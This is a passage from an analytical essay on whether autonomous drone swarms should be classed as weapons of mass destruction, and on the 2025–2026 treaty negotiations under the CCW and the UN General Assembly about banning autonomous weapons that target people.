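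Russell doesn't use this ratio, but it captures what he fears better than the total number of deaths does. It distinguishes the atomic bomb from the machete, which a death toll can't do. But it leaves out the people who designed and built the weapons, and the atomic bomb took a great many of them too.

### Swarms too large to control

In *Drone Swarms as Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Viveros Álvarez accepts that a small cluster of drones is not a WMD. But she argues that no operator can meaningfully control a swarm of thousands, and that its behaviour is therefore unpredictable. She concludes that large swarms are inherently indiscriminate and disproportionate.

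There is a gap between losing control of each drone and being unable to predict what the swarm will do. A gunner can't steer a shell after firing it but knows roughly where it will land. With more drones, the total number of mistakes can even become easier to predict. Suppose that each of 10,000 drones has a 1% chance of attacking the wrong target. The average number of wrong attacks is 100. The standard deviation, which measures how far the total usually strays from that average, is

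√[*np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)],

where *n* is the number of drones, *p* the chance that each one errs, and *ρ* the correlation between the errors of any two drones. If the errors are independent, *ρ* is zero and the standard deviation is about 10. The commander could then expect between 80 and 120 wrong attacks, which might well be unlawful but would hardly be a surprise.

A correlation of only 0.01 raises the standard deviation to about 100, so the swarm might make almost no mistakes on one day and several hundred on another. Errors would be correlated in Viveros Álvarez's example, in which one drone mistakes a school bus for a target and passes the error on, and the other drones attack more school buses. Her conclusion is therefore most plausible for swarms whose members share information or run the same software, since a swarm's size makes a shared error worse but doesn't cause it.

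She expects developers to reply that their software can distinguish soldiers from civilians. She answers that AI is too biased, too brittle and too likely to depart from its designers' aims, and that such a weapon would never pass the legal review required before use. There is good evidence of brittleness. Russell told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee about researchers who put barely visible markings on a small plastic turtle and caused an algorithm to misclassify it as a rifle. But "never" may be too strong, because her argument, like Kallenborn's, could weaken as software improves.

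Viveros Álvarez also argues that even if no treaty applied at once, states might avoid using a weapon that carried the stigma of being called a WMD, because they would fear condemnation.

The history of arms control gives some support to the argument that the stigma of being classed as weapons of mass destruction would help restrict these weapons. Kallenborn points out that China, Russia and the United States joined the treaties on chemical and biological weapons but not the landmine treaty. But stigma may not explain the difference. On the Future of Life Institute podcast, he said that armies gave up chemical and biological weapons partly because they had concluded that such weapons were not very useful and could harm their own side. Many armies want swarms, so stigma would have to overcome a much stronger military interest.

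The revulsion against poison gas is older than the term WMD and grew out of what gas did to people. Calling drones WMD may not make people feel the same revulsion toward them.

### Objections to the label

The political theorist Alex Leveringhaus objected to Russell's comparison after Russell gave a BBC Reith Lecture on AI in warfare. In the University of Surrey's *Reith lectures miss the point in debate about AI in the military*, he grants that one could make a case for banning small anti-personnel autonomous weapons but doubts that they are on a par with WMD. He says that people can abuse any weapon to kill illegally and indiscriminately, and that it isn't evident that autonomy creates a special problem.

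Rifles and artillery shells support his point, because they also kill more people when an army has more of them. The best reply is that a few people could send thousands of autonomous weapons to search for particular victims. Russell worries about this combination, which neither rifles nor shells offer. Riflemen can search a building, but 10,000 rifles need 10,000 people, any of whom might refuse, and although a few gun crews can fire 10,000 shells, the shells can't search for anyone. This answers the claim that autonomy makes no difference, but it doesn't show that autonomous weapons are comparable in destructive effect to the weapons on the UN's list, which they must be to count as weapons of mass destruction.

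Opponents can also argue that these weapons kill by conventional means. Kallenborn concedes that a person killed by a swarm dies from a bullet or an explosion. Supporters of the label could reply that the way a weapon kills can't be decisive, since blast and fire killed a large share of the victims at Hiroshima.

Kallenborn's more practical reply is that an organisation that develops protective suits would have no reason to work on drone swarms, whereas one that tries to prevent mass-casualty terrorism would. That is sensible, but it weakens the case for a general label. If the right classification depends on what each organisation does, governments could assign the work without deciding whether a swarm is a WMD.

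Some critics oppose adding any new weapons to the category. In the Future of Life Institute podcast, Russell said he had met a lot of resistance from people for whom WMD means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Kallenborn had heard from others who would keep the term for nuclear weapons alone. He replies to the first group that the UN definition deliberately left room for new weapons. He agrees with the second group that swarms could not match the largest nuclear bombs and deserve less attention than nuclear weapons, but thinks they are dangerous enough to matter. Chemical weapons fall just as far short of the largest nuclear bombs, yet they are classed as WMD.

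More broadly, critics object that the WMD label groups together weapons that have little in common, and that governments can exploit the confusion. Kallenborn takes this objection seriously because of the Iraq War. In 2003 the United States accused Iraq of hiding chemical and biological weapons, and critics argue that calling them WMD made people as afraid of them as of nuclear weapons. Adding drones would make the category even more varied.

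He replies that alternatives such as "CBRN" are just as mixed, whereas "mass destruction" at least suggests a question to ask about a new weapon. This is a fair defence of having a category based on reasons, though his three tests could define such a category without the name.

Kallenborn uses a poll to argue that the worry about political abuse of the term "WMD" is unfounded. In December 2012, only 17% of Americans surveyed for the *Washington Post* thought that their military should get involved in Syria's civil war. Support rose to 63% if the Syrian government used chemical weapons against its people, and to 70% if it lost control of them. Because the pollsters had asked specifically about chemical weapons, Kallenborn infers that people don't need to hear "WMD", or imagine a nuclear bomb, before they support a war.

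The poll can't support that conclusion, because nobody asked the same question with "WMD" in place of "chemical weapons". Support might have been 63% again, or 75%. Many respondents had heard officials call chemical weapons WMD for a decade, so the association could have influenced them even though the question didn't use the term.

The answers suggest that people cared more about the type of weapon than the number of victims. Conventional weapons had already killed tens of thousands of Syrians by the time of the poll, yet few respondents wanted to intervene. Support for intervening was highest if the Syrian government lost control of a stockpile, though that by itself would kill nobody. This fits Viveros Álvarez's belief that stigma matters, but it is evidence of a stigma against chemical weapons, which the Syrian government later used anyway. Barack Obama had warned that their use would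 change his thinking about intervention but did not carry out strikes, while Donald Trump did in 2017 and 2018.

Governments would be even more tempted to abuse the WMD label if applying it to drones could raise support for a war by anything close to 46 percentage points. Inspectors can look for a hidden stock of nerve gas, but whether a fleet of drones counts as an armed, fully autonomous drone swarm depends mainly on its software, which Kallenborn admits in his article for the Modern War Institute would be very hard to verify. A government that wanted a war could accuse another of having such swarms, and the accused government might find it almost impossible to disprove this.

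### Which reasons survive better recognition

Kallenborn warns in the same study that some states may want AFADS as "genocidal weapons". He writes that ethnic indicators are often physical and highly visible, so software might be able to detect them. That possibility is hard to reconcile with his moral test, under which an AFADS counts as a WMD because it can't tell people apart.

For a while, the same software might classify faces well enough for an attacker who didn't mind killing many people outside the target group, yet be far too unreliable to recognise a surrendering soldier. But as recognition improves, the danger of killing by profile grows, while the danger of failing to recognise a surrender shrinks.

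Suppose that 10,000 autonomous weapons each kill one person. If their owner sends them to kill soldiers and 10% of the victims are civilians, 1,000 civilians die. Better software that cuts the error rate to 0.1% would reduce that number to 10. If the owner instead wants to kill members of an ethnic group, all of them civilians, then all 10,000 victims are civilians with either software, but the better software raises the number of group members killed from 9,000 to 9,990.

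Under Kallenborn's moral test, the better weapon might avoid the WMD label in both cases, because it can tell people apart. He recommends that governments develop "ethical targeting" software that checks whether a target is civilian or military. He worries that such software could weaken moral opposition and help the weapons spread, but doesn't discuss whether it would also take them out of the WMD category. An owner who wanted to kill civilians could use much the same software to find them.

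To answer Leveringhaus, Kallenborn needs to identify a fault in the weapon itself. Tying the moral test to the legal duty of distinction would not give him one. An owner who kills an ethnic group violates that duty however accurate the weapon is, so the genocide swarm would always fail the test. But the violation would come from the owner's choice of profile, and a rifle would fail the same test when its owner shoots civilians.

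Viveros Álvarez's argument would hold somewhat longer, because even very accurate drones could share a rare error, and an operator still couldn't supervise thousands of them at once. But it would be harder to call the swarm inherently indiscriminate as such errors became rarer and engineers learned to contain them.

In the Future of Life Institute podcast, Russell said the real concern was the ease of launching more weapons. He called the software's ability to pick legitimate targets "a moving target" because he expects it to improve. Better recognition would strengthen his argument, because the weapons would become more attractive to someone who wanted to kill selectively, and launching them would take no more people than before.

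Autonomous weapons could also make the weapons already on the UN's list more dangerous. Kallenborn suggested in the podcast that if they let armies aim chemical or biological agents more precisely, armies would have one less reason to give up those agents. A drone carrying such an agent would be part of a WMD attack under any definition, but the danger here would come from greater control, which he elsewhere treats as the solution.

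The argument that very few people could kill very many therefore holds up best. It is a problem for anyone who wants a narrow category, because it applies equally to a swarm that obeys the law and kills only enemy soldiers. Russell partly accepts this, since he opposes lethal anti-personnel weapons in general, not only those aimed at civilians. Someone who thinks killing soldiers in war can be legitimate will want a further reason to call that swarm a WMD.

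### Six swarms compared

The table applies the arguments to six swarms. It assumes that the drones work, that all armed drones except the last group choose their own targets, and that those meant for people carry about as much explosive as a hand grenade. "Flawed software" means software that often confuses civilians with military targets. None of the six has a special method of action, so the table omits that test.

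| Swarm | Enough harm? | WMD for Kallenborn, with flawed software? | WMD for Kallenborn, with perfect recognition? | Does Russell's argument apply? | Does Viveros Álvarez's argument apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 103 unarmed drones | No | No, not a weapon | No | No | No |
| Ten armed drones | No | No, below his threshold | No | No | No, too few |
| 10,000 that attack only vehicles | Yes | Probably | No | Only in part | Yes |
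| 10,000 that attack people in uniform | Yes | Yes | No, if they also spare the wounded and those surrendering | Yes | Yes |
| 10,000 that attack an ethnic group | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes, most strongly | Yes |
| 10,000 piloted remotely | Yes | No | No | No, if each has a pilot | No, if each has a pilot |

The 103 unarmed drones, which match the American test swarm, are the easiest case to classify because Kallenborn says an unarmed swarm is not a weapon. Ten armed drones could still kill a head of state, but assassination is a different danger from mass killing. The ten drones might cross his threshold if they carried very large bombs, although ten aircraft with conventional bombs could do the same damage.

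A swarm that attacks only vehicles is harder to classify. AviationPros' *U.S. Army's New Drone Swarm May Be a Weapon of Mass Destruction* says that a tank-killing swarm the US Army was developing in 2020 fits Kallenborn's description. Tanks are easier to recognise than combatants, which is a reason not to class the swarm as a weapon of mass destruction. But Kallenborn worries that a drone might mistake a convoy of refugees for a convoy of soldiers, and a rule that covers only weapons aimed at people would not address that danger. Russell told the Lords committee that different arguments apply to larger weapons, such as submarines and fighter aircraft, so his objection applies to a tank-killing swarm only to the extent that a few people could use it to kill a great many crew members and passengers.

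If their software is flawed, swarms that attack vehicles, soldiers or an ethnic group get much the same result on Kallenborn's tests, although most people would find the last far worse. None of the three writers has a test that distinguishes the swarm that attacks an ethnic group from the others. Russell's argument applies most strongly to that swarm, but it also applies to the one that attacks people in uniform. These two swarms could be identical machines with different target profiles, and a label for the machine can't show which profile its owner will load.

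Whether people control a remotely piloted swarm depends on how many pilots it has. If ten people were supposed to control 10,000 drones, Viveros Álvarez would say that they had no meaningful control. Kallenborn suggests that inspectors could work out the number of drones beyond which human control becomes virtually impossible, and treat any larger swarm as autonomous. That test would work during an attack, but it would be less useful for drones in a warehouse, which might fly one at a time, each with its own pilot, or all at once after a software update.

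## Treaty rules for autonomous weapons that target people

States could agree on a treaty that directly forbids using profiles of people to select targets, without deciding whether the weapons are weapons of mass destruction (WMD). Most states that want new rules have taken this approach. By the end of November 2026, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) had an agreed text but no binding rule.

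### How the CCW works and what it leaves out

The Convention is a framework, and its restrictions on weapons are in five protocols. These deal with fragments that X-rays can't detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. A state joins the Convention by accepting at least two protocols, and each protocol binds only the states that accept it. Brazil could accept a new protocol on autonomous weapons while Russia stayed out. But the 128 parties take decisions by consensus, so Russia could stop the others from adopting it. Human Rights Watch, in *UN* (2025), names India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the countries that have repeatedly used this rule to block talks on a binding instrument.

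Critics also object to the CCW's scope. It applies to armed conflict, including civil wars for states that accepted a 2001 amendment, so it would not cover police using autonomous weapons against a crowd. Armed groups can't join it, and although the amended Convention binds them in civil wars, it doesn't cover criminal gangs outside armed conflict. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports a warning from the UN human rights office that autonomous weapons targeting people could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminal organisations unless states prohibit them. About a third of the world's states are not parties to the Convention.

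Human Rights Watch considers the UN General Assembly more inclusive, and officials from 96 countries attended the Assembly's first meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2025. The Assembly can adopt a treaty by vote and open it for signature, though it can't impose one on states. It did this with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus at the conference that negotiated the text.

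The case for keeping the talks in the CCW is that the countries most likely to buy autonomous weapons in bulk already take part. Delegates made this case repeatedly at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Japan pointed to the participation of major players, South Korea warned that separate efforts could undermine each other, and the United Kingdom valued the forum's grounding in humanitarian law. South Africa wanted a clear mandate to negotiate but also cautioned against moving the talks elsewhere. Russia called discussion in other forums counterproductive, but its support for the CCW is less reassuring because the forum works by consensus, which gives Russia a veto.

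Negotiations can begin without consensus under Article 8 of the Convention, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026). A state proposes a protocol in writing, and the UN Secretary-General asks all the parties for their views. If a majority (at least 65) agree, he convenes a negotiating conference open to all states. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that 70 parties had said by early September that they supported moving to negotiations, which would be enough if they all agreed to a conference under Article 8.

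But a government that speaks in favour of negotiations may not want to force them on the United States and Russia. Article 8 also requires states to adopt a new protocol in the same manner as the Convention, which they adopted by consensus in 1980. A majority could start the conference, but Russia could then argue that they needed its agreement to adopt a protocol.

### A ban on profiles of people

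The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes the main alternative to the WMD label, which is two tiers of rules. States would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly. They would restrict all others by limiting the types of target and the area, duration, situations and scale of use.

The ICRC drafted treaty language for the ban on targeting people in *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). States could not develop or use a weapon triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of a person, or one "the target profile of which otherwise represents one or more persons". The first half resembles the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 landmine treaty and would cover a sentry gun that fires at any warm body. The second half would cover a weapon that identifies its targets using a list of faces or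 a description of a uniform.

The wording applies to weapons "designed or used" in this way, so an army could not escape the ban by building a weapon to attack tanks and then loading a profile of men aged 12 to 60. The ban also sets no minimum number of weapons or deaths, whereas a government could evade Kallenborn's threshold by staying one drone below it.

A ban on profiles of people would not protect people inside objects that autonomous weapons may still attack. A government that wanted to kill the men of a rebellious district could load a profile of the pickup trucks they drive. The ICRC's second clause would remove most of this danger by restricting autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. This would exclude objects that the law of war treats as military objectives only because of their location, purpose or use. The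 ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian service. A weapon that began searching for the bus while it carried soldiers might hit it after it had gone back to carrying civilians.

The ICRC gives three reasons for banning anti-personnel autonomous weapons. First, it struggles to imagine realistic combat in which they would not create a significant risk of unlawful killing, including of wounded or surrendering soldiers. Second, police might adopt them, probably in breach of human rights law. Third, states, armed groups or criminals could acquire, modify or misuse them. Better recognition software would weaken only the first reason.

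The ban would also mean giving up Arkin's hope that robots might spare civilians, even in the narrow situations where he thought this most likely. It would cover Renic's example of uniformed enemies on the deck of a ship. The ICRC's position assumes that armies would not limit such weapons to the easy cases. The American drone programme gives that assumption some support, because it loosened its standard for choosing targets over time.

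Stop Killer Robots wants the same ban on anti-personnel systems, but worries that the talks' increasing focus on compliance with international law may play down the broader importance of meaningful human control over force. The ICRC asked for a CCW protocol, with talks in 2027, while Stop Killer Robots said that starting negotiations mattered more than the exact procedure or forum.

Neither organisation made the ban a condition for starting negotiations. On 1 September 2026 Human Rights Watch told the experts that the prohibitions should extend to weapons that target people, but that changes of this kind "can wait for negotiations". Its statement, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or strengthen it. This was sensible if the alternative was no text at all, but a state that had kept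 the ban out of the draft could later say that the matter was closed.

### The American and Russian positions

At the September preparatory meeting, the United States praised the experts' work and asked to expand it through a mandate lasting several years, more sessions each year, and subgroups on particular legal and technical questions, according to the United Nations transcript. It also proposed that states voluntarily exchange information on how they apply existing law. These measures would help clarify the law but would not ban any weapon.

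US domestic policy is similar. The January 2023 version of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It sets no fixed level and doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. Some defensive systems with a supervising operator, such as a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, are exempt, but only if they attack objects, not people.

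A weapon that selects people therefore has to pass the senior review. The directive does not ban such weapons, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive also applies the department's ethical principles for AI, which include minimising unintended bias. The directive binds only the department, which could rewrite it without asking any other country.

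Russia resists new rules more openly. In the same transcript, its delegate says that existing law fully applies and that his government sees no convincing argument for preventive restrictions or bans. He says autonomous weapons have "big advantages" that could reduce the harm of their use under humanitarian law. He accepts that people should control the weapons but wants each state to decide how.

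Russia and the United States both accept that a person who uses an autonomous weapon must obey the law, and neither accepts that targeting people by profile is unlawful in itself. Unlike Russia, the United States has published a review procedure that its own weapons must go through. The procedure might stop a badly tested weapon, but it would not protect people from a government that had decided on a massacre and controlled the reviewers.

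Turkey and India were also wary. According to the United Nations, Turkey told the experts on 4 September that their work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. India supported further deliberation in the CCW and wanted states to avoid stigmatising new technologies. Viveros Álvarez, by contrast, counts on the stigma of the WMD label to restrain states.

### What the experts agreed in September 2026

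The group of governmental experts finished its report on 4 September, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), lists two earlier official drafts, dated 7 July and 3 September. Comparing comments on the drafts with comments on the final version shows where the text became weaker.

The chair told the preparatory meeting that the agreed elements have five main parts. The first characterises lethal autonomous weapons. The second affirms that international humanitarian law applies and includes related prohibitions and regulations. The third requires "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict. The fourth sets out measures to reduce risk during a weapon's life, based on a requirement that people can understand its use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. The fifth covers responsibility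 and accountability.

The text's characterisation of autonomous weapons covers those that select targets from a category. This includes weapons that could target people by profile, but the text doesn't ban them. The ICRC had complained that the July draft contained no prohibition on weapons designed or used to target people. Human Rights Watch was still asking for that prohibition three days before the experts finished, and the known changes after that mostly weakened the text. Attacks on people remain subject to the general restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. Using a swarm programmed to kill an ethnic group would break that law anyway, but using one to kill soldiers in uniform might not.

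The December 2025 draft would have indirectly excluded all people as targets by restricting autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, but that limit had disappeared by July. The draft the experts had before them on 1 September still listed possible restrictions on scale, type of target, time, space and the number of engagements as part of human control. These restrictions might have done more to prevent mass killing than anything else in the text, since a commander limited to 20 engagements can't kill 10,000 people with one order.

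Delegations later disagreed about how much of this part survived. Italy said that the report contained concrete measures for human control. Panama regretted the loss of measures on how to apply human judgement and control in practice. France was broadly pleased but said that limits on a system changing its own mission parameters were missing. Human Rights Watch had wanted to keep an assurance that only a human could change a weapon's targets and mission. Without such a rule, a state could argue that these elements did not require it to stop software from widening a profile by itself, though existing law would still apply to any resulting attacks.

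The least certain point is whether the final report kept the safeguards on bias. The draft of 1 September referred to preventing and mitigating bias, and on 3 September Armenia welcomed the safeguards on "reliability and bias" in the latest version, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript. Human Rights Watch says that the final report contains no references to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Its list of the cuts does not mention bias, so the safeguards on bias may have remained, but this is only inferred from the omission. Even if they did remain, a duty to reduce bias would not protect a group that the weapon's owner had chosen to kill.

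Three other omissions affect how many weapons states could accumulate and who could get them. The final report dropped the references to design and development. On 3 September the chair had already removed a paragraph that, according to Austria, dealt with manufacturing among other things. He explained that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening states' existing duties. Armenia regretted that the revised draft did not address the transfer of autonomous weapons and their possible diversion to other users. Under elements that deal mainly with use, a government could stockpile large numbers of anti-personnel autonomous weapons and promise to use them lawfully.

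Third, the final text refers only to international humanitarian law, according to Human Rights Watch, whereas the draft referred to applicable international law more generally. This leaves out human rights law, which protects people from their own police in peacetime. The change removed the part of the draft most relevant to repression, though this was perhaps predictable in a treaty on the conduct of war.

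### The October vote and the Review Conference

In October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee approved another resolution on autonomous weapons. The ICRC, quoted by Anews, described it as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. A year earlier, Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) reported a committee vote of 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions. The full Assembly then adopted that resolution by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, as the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) records. The first such resolution won 164 committee votes in 2023, so the number of supporters has hardly grown in three years, but the request has become more direct. The 2025 resolution asked the CCW to complete the elements with a view to future negotiations, and by 2026 the experts had completed them.

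Other counts of support are lower because they measure stronger commitments. Stop Killer Robots says that 130 countries have expressed support for a binding instrument. Only 76 had backed a move to negotiations by early September. Voting for a resolution commits a government to little, and some of the 163 that did so may have had a non-binding instrument in mind.

The Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended in the early hours of 21 November. Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference start negotiating binding rules. About 100 countries supported having binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots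 End Without Binding Agreement*, which relied on Reuters.

Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference president said states had agreed on "develop" instead. The article relied on a French-language Swiss broadcaster, so "develop" may be a translation of "elaborate", the word used in the English accounts of the mandate. The experts now have until 2028 to elaborate an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol.

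The new mandate is a little stronger than the old one. The experts' earlier task, set out in a meeting report by the United Nations (2025), was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". They now have to produce the instrument itself. The new mandate's use of "elaborate" doesn't rule out a treaty, since the word is common in UN mandates for drafting treaties, such as the one that led to the UN convention on cybercrime. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, told reporters that the path to a treaty was "still open". But the mandate doesn't guarantee one, and the opponents of binding rules can still withhold their agreement in 2028.

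Campaigners saw the agreement as a delay. According to the Los Angeles Times, Max Tegmark complained that states had agreed only to talk for a fourteenth year. The delay will matter if armies buy large numbers of anti-personnel autonomous weapons before 2028, because a ban would then require them to give up weapons they own, which is usually harder than promising not to buy them.

In March Robert in den Bosch, the experts' chair, had told Olivia Le Poidevin of Reuters that without agreement some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty. Countries did this for landmines after the CCW's members restricted but did not ban them in 1996. Canada invited other governments to negotiate a full ban elsewhere, and they opened the treaty for signature in December 1997, little more than a year later.

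### Four treaty models

Earlier treaties show what a rule on autonomous weapons might achieve. The table compares three of them with a new protocol based on the ICRC's wording. For this comparison, the core of that protocol is the ban on targeting people.

| Treaty | What it bans | How members check compliance | Effect on mass stockpiles | Effect on small illicit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Developing, making, stockpiling, transferring or using chemical weapons | Declarations, routine inspections and short-notice inspections on request | Strong, for declared stocks | Limited, mostly through national criminal law and controls on chemicals |
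| Landmine treaty, 1997 | Developing, making, stockpiling, transferring or using anti-personnel mines | Annual reports, with fact-finding missions if members approve them | Strong among members, none on states outside | Limited, since armed groups make their own |
| CCW protocol on blinding lasers, 1995 | Using or transferring lasers specifically designed to blind permanently | No inspections | Weak, because members may make and store them | Some, through the ban on transfers |
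| New CCW protocol, ICRC wording | Developing or using autonomous weapons that target people | Nothing agreed | Uncertain, because the clause does not mention possession | Weak, unless states add controls on transfers |

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the most ambitious model. Its members declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and inspectors confirmed in 2023 that the last of these had been destroyed. Many dangerous chemicals, like drones, have peaceful uses, so the treaty counts a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that suit that purpose. For example, inspectors can question a small waterworks that holds a thousand tonnes of chlorine.

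That question works less well for drones. An army in a trench war has an obvious use for a million piloted drones, so we can infer little about its intentions from the size of its arsenal. The army may also be able to make those drones autonomous with a software update, whereas a factory needs more than that to turn chlorine into nerve gas.

The chemical treaty also shows how a determined government can cheat. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up its declared stockpile, but UN-backed investigators found that its forces used the nerve agent sarin against the town of Khan Shaykhun in 2017. The attack killed dozens of people with a hidden quantity too small to fight a war with.

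The landmine treaty resembles the ICRC's proposal most closely, because it bans a weapon for being triggered by a person, however few people it kills. It has no standing inspectorate, yet its members have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, announced their withdrawal in 2025. A treaty on autonomous weapons could also lose members that feel threatened by Russia, perhaps sooner, if Russia used the weapons against their neighbours.

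The ICRC cites the protocol on blinding lasers as proof that early action works, because states banned those weapons before their use became widespread. But the comparison makes a new protocol on autonomous weapons look easier to achieve than it is. Armies lost little by giving up lasers designed to blind people permanently, since they can still use lasers to measure distances or disable enemy sensors, even if these sometimes blind someone by accident. Anti-personnel autonomous weapons could be much more useful to them than blinding lasers. Still, the United States, Russia and China all joined the laser protocol, though they have not joined the landmine treaty.

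If the aim is to prevent mass killing, the chemical and landmine treaties are better models than the laser protocol, because they ban possession as well as use. The ICRC's clause uses the words "develop and use", so a state that bought finished weapons abroad could claim it had done neither until it launched them. Negotiators could fix this by adding production, stockpiling and transfer, as the chemical and landmine treaties do. But the experts could not even agree to keep their references to design and development.

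### Checking software

Inspections would be much better at finding a large illegal arsenal than a small one. Suppose that a state owns a million drones and that inspectors examine *k* of them at random. If a share *q* of the drones carries forbidden software, the chance of finding at least one is roughly

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*.

If 100,000 of the million drones carry the software, a sample of 30 would reveal at least one about 96% of the time. If only 100 carry it, which is enough to kill a crowd but far too few to empty a city, the same sample would reveal one about 0.3% of the time. Inspectors would then need to examine about 30,000 drones for a 95% chance of finding one.

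These figures depend on inspectors recognising the software and on the owner having already installed it. But armies would not willingly show their targeting code to foreigners, and an owner could keep the forbidden version on a server until the inspectors had left.

Inspectors might instead check the equipment for signs such as the on-board computers and missing antennas that investigators noticed at Zaporizhzhia. But lock-on drones, whose pilots choose the targets, also need an on-board computer. Banning the computer would therefore ban a lawful weapon that armies value, and requiring an antenna would not prove that anyone used it.

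Records may be the more practical check. A treaty could require each weapon to log what it attacked, which profile it used and who authorised the mission, so that investigators could compare the log with the bodies. States removed this kind of traceability, among other ideas, from the experts' text. Logs would come too late for the victims, and a government planning genocide would not keep accurate ones. They would help most in ordinary wars, where a commander who expects an inquiry may be more careful.

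A treaty would limit armed groups' access to these weapons mainly by restraining states. If Russell is right that such groups could not mass-produce the weapons themselves, a ban on production and transfer would do more to stop them from getting large numbers than any inspection of the groups. The ban would do little to stop someone from converting a few dozen commercial drones at home, which would remain a police matter.

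### Which rules need the WMD label

None of the four treaty models depends on calling a weapon a WMD. In the preamble to the Chemical Weapons Convention, states declare a wish to eliminate all WMD, but their duties follow from the treaty's own definition of a chemical weapon. The landmine treaty and the laser protocol cover weapons that few people would call WMD. A new protocol could likewise ban weapons that target people by profile by describing them, without using the label. The label would matter directly for the treaties on outer space and the seabed.

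Within the CCW, arguing that autonomous weapons are WMD might even hinder efforts to ban them. Article 8 allows proposals for protocols on further categories of conventional weapons, so a government that wanted to stop the talks could agree that the weapons are WMD and say the subject belongs elsewhere. The natural alternative, the UN's item on new types of WMD, leads to another body that works by consensus.
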